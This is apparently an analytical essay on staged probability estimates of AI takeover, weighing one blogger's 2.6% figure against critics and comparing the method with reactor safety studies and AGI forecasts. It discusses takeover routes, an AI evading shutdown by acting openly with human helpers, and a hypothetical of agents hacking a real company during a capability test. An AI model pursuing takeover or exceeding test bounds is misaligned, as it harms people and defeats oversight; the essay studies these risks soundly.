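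In this example the mistake makes the risk too high. People who had lived alongside superintelligence for 67 years would probably have found a stable way to live with it, so 2093 should be much safer than the first few years. With a 1% risk in each of the first ten years and 0.01% in each year after that, the total is about 10%. The example counts against anyone who assigns probabilities to stages without imagining the world in which each stage comes up. Bentham's Bulldog did this in his remark about the outside view, but he gives specific reasons for the five numbers in his actual estimate, so the example doesn't refute them.

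However, his way of allowing for disagreement lowers the total. Suppose a pessimist thinks each safeguard has an 80% chance of failing, for a total of 33%, and he gives the pessimist a 10% chance of being right. If he takes a weighted average of their probabilities at each stage and then multiplies, he gets 3.8%. If he takes a weighted average of their totals instead, he gets 5.6%. The second method is correct if the pessimist is either right about all the stages or wrong about all of them, as with the shared causes described earlier.

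### What "RLHF" meant, and evidence counted twice

Harms asks why the second and third safeguards are separate, since both are ways of making AI safe. Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism about better methods include steering an AI's drives with reinforcement learning and training it in many environments. But anyone considering the third safeguard has to assume that ordinary training, which includes much of this, has already failed.

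Harms suggests merging the two 70% estimates, which gives a 91% chance that somebody makes AI safe. The merged number is a useful check because a person can be comfortable with 70% twice and still hesitate at 91%. If Bentham's Bulldog would say 80% when asked directly for the merged probability, his total should be 5.8% instead of 2.6%.

Some of his other suggestions don't repeat the second stage. Researchers might build a lie detector for AI, or get weaker AI systems to do much of the alignment research. Harms doubts that these would be enough. He says that catching an AI planning to seize power doesn't fix the AI, and that people would have to check research done by an AI they can't trust.

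Part of the dispute came from a misunderstanding. Bentham's Bulldog wrote that enough reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) might make AI safe. In RLHF, developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Harms objected that this teaches a model to say what its raters want to hear, and that companies may make little use of it when building superintelligence. A commenter called 1a3orn then pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog had used "RLHF" to mean current alignment methods in general.

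Harms accepted this and added a note to his post that much of his section on default alignment might fail. Another commenter in the *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* thread thought Harms had conceded too much, because the broader meaning doesn't fit every use of the term in the review.

The correction strengthens Bentham's Bulldog's case at the second stage but weakens it at the third. If "RLHF" means one technique, there are plenty of others to try after it fails. If it means everything that companies currently do to make AI safe, all of that has failed by the third stage, and he has less reason to expect that the next set of methods will work 70% of the time.

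### Near misses and shutdown

Bentham's Bulldog would be very surprised if AI went from harmless to world-conquering with nothing in between. He expects at least one disaster larger than Chernobyl first, and thinks people would then shut the technology down. He puts the chance of such a shutdown at "around coinflip odds" in the text but at 60% in his list. Using 50% would raise the total from 2.6% to 3.2%.

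Harms agrees that there will be a dangerous period before AI can take over, but doubts that it will frighten enough people in time. He divides the stage into five requirements: the AI has to be scary, people have to notice, they have to join together to stop it, they have to win, and they have to ban the technology more or less permanently. He then borrows the blogger's own arithmetic, in which five requirements at 80% each have about a one-in-three chance of all being met. That chance of a successful shutdown raises the total from 2.6% to 4.4%.

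Harms is using the method he had just criticised. His requirements are connected, since an AI that terrifies everyone is also easier to notice and easier to unite against. Their probabilities need to average 90% to reach 60% overall, which isn't absurd if they are all conditional on a big enough scare. But the list does show how much has to happen for this stage to occur. Bentham's Bulldog expects a disaster to be followed by a shutdown, while Harms thinks a disaster is more likely to make governments close civilian projects and spend heavily on their own.

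They also disagree about how large a scare is needed. When Harms asked for the smallest sufficient warning, Bentham's Bulldog suggested the first time an AI commits a murder or runs a long-standing criminal enterprise. That is a much lower threshold than a disaster larger than Chernobyl, and such an event could easily occur without leading to a worldwide ban.

The last stage has a similar problem. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AI might be unable to win partly because it might have to run experiments that people would notice. Harms replies that by this point nobody has stopped it, so it could run them openly, with money and human helpers. The reason is much weaker once one assumes the earlier stages, but this has little effect on the total, which would be only 3.2 per cent even if AI were certain to win.

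### What the five stages leave out

Harms lists several routes to disaster that the five stages don't cover. Someone might deliberately use AI to kill everyone, a single power-seeking system might defeat humanity even if most AIs are safe, or people might gradually lose control to AIs that outcompete them. There may also be routes that nobody has thought of.

Bentham's Bulldog counts deliberate misuse separately, but the other routes belong in his estimate. On his numbers, there is an 82% chance that people build superintelligent agents and make them safe by some method. When Harms restated the second stage, Bentham's Bulldog accepted a version in which only "the large majority" of these AIs are aligned. If a takeover still happened in 3% of the worlds covered by that 82%, his total would nearly double, to 5%.

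He may also have missed ways humanity could survive. In a footnote to *against if anyone builds it everyone dies*, he says he considered including a probability that something he hadn't thought of would save us, but decided against it. A 20% chance of that would lower the estimate from 2.6% to 2.1%.

His total also includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence, while the book's title is about what happens if somebody does. Harms notes that Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban and think one is possible, so a forecaster who expects a ban to prevent disaster partly agrees with them. If Bentham's Bulldog assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, his total is 2.9%. If he also leaves out the chance of a later shutdown, the remaining three numbers multiply to 7.2%. Harms thinks that anyone who puts the risk below 5% once superintelligence exists is overconfident or uninformed, so his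 objection applies if he means the 2.9% figure but not if he means the 7.2% figure.

### How much the corrections are worth

The largest correction the general charge could support is to raise the later chances of failure to account for earlier failures. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, the problem is harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, and the companies that relied on that training probably misjudged it. Better methods and an attempted shutdown are then both more likely to fail. The table shows the effect of raising both chances of failure to 60%, along with some of the other changes.

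| Change to the estimate | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| AI is certain to be able to win | 3.2% |
| Undo all possible hedging | 3.6% |
| A shutdown works only a third of the time | 4.4% |
| Ordinary training fails 60% of the time instead of 30% | 5.2% |
| Better methods fail 60% of the time instead of 30%, and a shutdown fails 60% instead of 40% | 7.8% |
| Ordinary training, better methods and a shutdown each fail 60% of the time | 16% |

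Only the small correction for hedging rests entirely on the general charge. The charge also gives a reason to look for the change that leads to 7.8%, but it doesn't establish that 60% is the right number. That depends on whether later methods share the weaknesses of present ones, and whether companies that misjudged their training would also misjudge a warning. Bentham's Bulldog could say that his 30% already accounts for the failure of ordinary training, and that he would otherwise have given better methods only a 10% chance of failing. This is hard to believe in full because his reasons at the two stages overlap.

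The other changes depend on claims about AI and about how people would respond to it. Anyone who thinks ordinary training will probably fail needs evidence about training. Someone could fully accept Yudkowsky's complaint about staged estimates and still agree with Bentham's Bulldog that ordinary training will probably work. Even the estimate in the last row is far below the near-certainty that Bentham's Bulldog set out to criticise.

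### What a smaller incident could show

Like Carlsmith, Bentham's Bulldog cites Chernobyl as a precedent for a strong public reaction. Harms replies that the world didn't close all its nuclear plants afterwards and is still building new ones. A partial response like that wouldn't be enough for the fourth stage, which needs a ban that holds everywhere until researchers have solved alignment.

A smaller AI incident would be weak evidence about this stage, however people responded. For example, AI agents might break into a real company's computers during a test of their hacking ability, and their developer might then pause some of its training for two weeks.

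The pause would mildly support Bentham's Bulldog's argument, because it would show that a developer can be willing to give up time and money after an incident that killed nobody. The support would be weaker if the developer had taken weeks to notice what its agents had done, since people can't shut down an AI over a near miss they haven't detected.

But agents that break into a company while trying to do well on a hacking test aren't attempting to take control from humanity. The response would also be much smaller than the one Bentham's Bulldog has in mind, since one developer would have paused some of its own work and nobody would have stopped its competitors. So this case doesn't show what governments would do if an AI killed thousands of people.

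A reader who learned of such an incident might therefore change her estimate a little in either direction. Suppose she started with the blogger's 40% chance that a shutdown fails. If she thinks a response this modest is one and a half times as likely in a world where a shutdown would fail as in one where it would work, her 40% should rise to 50%, and the total to 3.2%. If she is more impressed that the developer paused at all, and reverses that ratio, the 40% should fall to 31%, and the total to 2.0%.

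## How staged forecasts have fared where the answer became known

Nobody can yet check whether 2.6% or 5% was a good estimate for AI takeover, but people have used the same method on other questions, some of which now have answers.

### Kaufman's defence

In his 2016 reply to Yudkowsky, Kaufman gave an example of a conditional probability from his cryonics estimate. Revival might fail because simulating his brain would cost too much, but he thought this fairly unlikely because a world that had reached that stage would probably have very cheap computers. He had also considered other routes, such as physically repairing the frozen body, but he put that below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the tissue are so toxic. He wanted cryonics to work, so he was not a motivated sceptic, and he had chosen the probability at which he would sign up before he built the model.

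He admitted that his first version mistakenly had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

Cryonics has no result to check either, so Kaufman asked for more examples and offered one, the conversion funnel. Suppose 20% of the visitors to a shop's website open a product page, 10% of those put the product in their basket, and 30% of those pay. Then 0.6% of visitors buy it. Kaufman says such estimates do pretty well, and much better than guessing the final rate directly, though he gives no figures. This is plausible, but the shop can count the people who reached the basket and see how many of them paid, while a takeover forecaster has no such counts and has to imagine the earlier stages.

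To test whether people give stages probabilities that are too low, researchers would need many staged forecasts collected before the results were known. If they had 100 unrelated events, each with a staged estimate of 5%, about five should happen if the estimates are accurate. Ten or more would be good evidence of a bias, because luck alone would produce that many only about 3% of the time. Researchers would also need direct forecasts of the same events, since Yudkowsky's advice to abandon the method makes sense only if the alternative does better.

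Silver's 2% forecast can't show how staged forecasts generally fare. Yudkowsky chose it because it failed, and people rarely write essays about candidates who were given a 2% chance and lost.

### Splitting up quantities

Psychologists have run controlled comparisons of the two methods, though on quantities instead of probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate quantities such as the area of the United States. Some guessed the answer directly, and others estimated factors whose product is the answer. The table gives the average error as a ratio, so 2 means people were typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

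| Quantity | Correct answer | Error of direct guesses | Error when built from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| World wheat harvest, bushels a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US, yearly | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
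| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Splitting the question helped on five of the six problems with answers in the millions or billions, and hurt on three of the other four. MacGregor and Armstrong had predicted the improvement on large numbers because people struggle to judge them and tend to guess too low. About three quarters of the direct guesses at the yearly number of car accidents were below 1.5 million, but the answer was 24 million. In two earlier studies that they reanalysed, splitting had helped on all nine problems with very large and uncertain answers.

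Breaking an estimate into parts fails when the parts are no easier to judge than the whole, or when the errors all go in the same direction. If the estimates of two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. On the immigration question, the typical estimate of the US population was wrong by a factor of two.

None of these answers was a probability. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to make the opposite error with very small numbers and guess too high. Their example was an American's chance of dying of botulism next year (1 in 100 million), but they didn't test it. If they are right, a staged estimate should be more accurate than a direct one when the true probability is tiny. When it is 20% or 50%, splitting the question may make the estimate worse. A forecaster would therefore need to know roughly how likely takeover is before using this research to choose a method.

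Some ways of splitting a forecast use a weighted average instead of multiplication. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) analyses a method in which the forecaster estimates a quantity under each of several conditions, then weights the estimates by how likely the conditions are. Carlsmith's proposal for handling a shared cause works the same way. Adding conditions can't drive the answer to zero, because a weighted average is never below the lowest number in it.

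### Reactor safety studies

Nuclear engineers have used staged estimates for rare disasters for half a century. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which concluded that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plant accidents to kill large numbers of people.

Such a study starts with an event that could begin an accident and multiplies its frequency by the chance that each safeguard then fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, its backup generators then fail 1 time in 1,000, and in a fifth of those cases the operators don't restore power in time. This sequence damages the reactor core once in 100,000 years. The engineers do the same for every other sequence they can think of and add up the results. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018)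 describes a study of the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland with more than 200 starting events, including a sun storm and three kinds of aircraft crash, and millions of sequences. Carlsmith's six premises are more like a single, very broad sequence.

The multiplication goes badly wrong if one cause can disable several safeguards. Zio (2025) warns engineering students that they must put a number on such failures to avoid "gross underestimation of risk". The simplest way to do this is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all the similar components too. If a pump fails with probability Q, the chance that both of two pumps fail is:

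βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

Suppose each of two pumps fails 1% of the time. If the failures were independent, both would fail 1 time in 10,000. The beta-factor model, with β at 10%, gives about 1 in 900, eleven times as high. With four pumps, independence gives 1 in 100 million, but the beta-factor model still gives about 1 in 1,000, so the extra pumps hardly help.

Engineers can estimate β from records of past failures, but nobody has such records for the stages of AI takeover. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes a database of failures that share a cause, which the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory keep and use to fit a more detailed model related to the beta-factor model. Since 2009, their updates have excluded events from before 1997 because shared-cause failures had become much rarer.

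The table compares predicted rates of core damage with the record. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

| Source | One core-damage accident per |
|---|---|
| WASH-1400 (1975) | 20,000 reactor-years |
| Recent studies of US plants, average | 20,000 reactor-years |
| World record, five accidents | 3,000 reactor-years |
| US record, one accident | 3,840 reactor-years |

At WASH-1400's rate, the world's 15,000 reactor-years should have produced 0.75 accidents. There were five, and the chance of five or more would be about 0.1%. But three of them were at Fukushima in 2011, where a single earthquake and tsunami struck all three reactors. Treating them as independent would repeat the mistake that the beta-factor model corrects. If Fukushima counts once, there were three accidents, and the chance of three or more would be about 4%. The US record, which is the fairest comparison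 for a study of American plants, includes one accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979. At WASH-1400's rate, there was a 17% chance of at least one, so the US record is weak evidence either way.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, NRC analysts Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) reject the worldwide comparison because it treats all reactors as interchangeable. They point out that reactors differ in design and location, and that owners have improved them after each accident. Wheatley and colleagues reply that most reactors come from a few designs and face similar dangers, so pooling them can provide some information about the overall risk.

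To get more data, Wheatley and colleagues also count near misses. For each event that could have led to core damage, they estimate the chance that it would have, then add up these chances. By this measure, the risk at US plants fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, and the recent rate matches the predictions of current safety studies. For 1969 to 1979, they cite an NRC estimate of one accident per 430 reactor-years, more than 40 times WASH-1400's rate. That estimate may overstate the early risk because the NRC treated core damage at Three Mile Island as certain, although a valve that stuck open might have closed. Counting near misses is also not a fully independent check on safety studies, because the chances assigned to them come from the same kind of model. Those models had missed 30% of the significant near misses at US plants between 2000 and 2010.

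WASH-1400's estimate was probably too low for the reactors of its day, by an uncertain amount. Omissions seem to have contributed more to the error than the individual numbers in such studies. Siu and colleagues report that component failure rates broadly matched the operating data, and that early experts had overestimated how often the events that start accidents would occur. But WASH-1400 gave no figures for core damage caused by earthquakes or by fires inside the plant, and engineers developed detailed fire models only after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. Around 1990, a French study found that a shut-down reactor could, in some conditions, be about as dangerous as one at full power, and analysts had to add accident sequences during shutdown as well.

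This supports the critics' complaints about missing routes and shared causes, but not their complaint that forecasters choose middling numbers out of caution. It also gives Kaufman some support, because the engineers improved their estimates by adding what was missing and continued to multiply probabilities. The list of accident sequences was useful even when the total probability was doubtful. According to an NRC history, the agency told its staff to be cautious with these methods two months before the Three Mile Island accident. But WASH-1400 had already listed small coolant leaks and operator error as important causes of a meltdown, and both contributed to the accident.

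### Ten stages to AGI by 2043

The best-known long list of stages in AI forecasting comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They entered it in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they take to require wide deployment. Their forecast is about the technology, not takeover, and it can't be scored until 2043 unless such AI arrives sooner.

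| Stage, by 2043 | Probability given the earlier stages | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| 2. A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Massive growth in chips and electric power | 46% | 1.1% |
| 6. No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
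| 7. No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% |
| 8. No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
| 9. No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| 10. No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that ten multiplied probabilities are "almost fated to produce low odds". They answer that their stages are general enough to cover most routes, and that they conditioned each probability on the earlier stages. For instance, they assume that a world close to AGI will build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's. They also make the fair point that some dangers grow with success, because AI that threatens jobs and the military balance makes regulation and war more likely.

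The order of the stages is odd, though. If the world has already built the chips and power plants by 2043, no war or depression stopped it, so stages 8 and 10 should be close to 100%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that some stages might work better in a different order but say that this matters little for 2043. They are right that the effect is small, since deleting all five derailments only raises the overall probability from 0.4% to 1.1%.

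Most of the disagreement must be about the first five stages, especially the 16%. They estimate that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and will improve at most a hundredfold in 15 years, which leaves a thousandfold gap. AGI would then be cheap enough only if it needed less than a thousandth of the computation they attribute to a brain. They are 80% sure that the requirement is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that AGI needs so little computation is about 17%, very close to their 16%.

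Software has advanced quickly since they wrote. By 2026, AI agents could do fairly long pieces of research. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), for example, used them to write 1,499 varied forecasting questions and find the answers several months later. Work like this makes the 60% for algorithms look low. It may also be relevant to the 16%, if AI turns out to do skilled work with much less computation than a brain. It is weaker evidence about robots, or about whether AI can quickly learn skills that take people years of practice.

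If a reader raises the probability of the first stage to 90% and lowers the central guess for computation a hundredfold, the third stage rises to about 37% and the total to 1.4%. To get well above that, she would also have to raise the probabilities of several other stages or reject the demanding definition.

Takeover may not need AI that meets Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's definition. They point out that an AI that attacks humanity once, with a virus for example, needn't be cheap or able to do most jobs. Anyone who used their 0.4% as the first stage of a takeover estimate would therefore leave out such attacks.

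### Chains of questions that forecasters can score

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) is closer to a test. The researchers interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters about events that would change their minds about AI risk, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely human extinction from AI by 2100 would be if the event did or didn't happen.

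McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much the forecasters expected its answer to change their forecasts, weighting each possible answer by its likelihood. The highest-scoring question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and people responding badly, reached 6.3% of the maximum possible score. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting sites reached 0.3%. Because the scores are based on the forecasters' own expectations, they don't measure whether anyone's probabilities are right.

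The questions begin to resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking then whether forecasters change their minds as much as they had expected. This would directly test Yudkowsky's claim that an imagined surprise moves people less than a real one. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance and says she would raise that to 3% if AI systems shut many people out of an election. If that happens and she raises it to 10%, her conditional estimate was too low by her own later judgment. Many forecasters would have to do this before it looked like a general bias, since other news could also have changed their minds.

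Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series on the forecasting site, includes the extinction question, four of the most informative indicators, and four pairs of questions linking the indicators to extinction. The series runs until 2100, but researchers could test the method sooner with a controlled comparison of staged and direct estimates on chains of everyday questions that resolve within months, as Bosse and colleagues' questions did.
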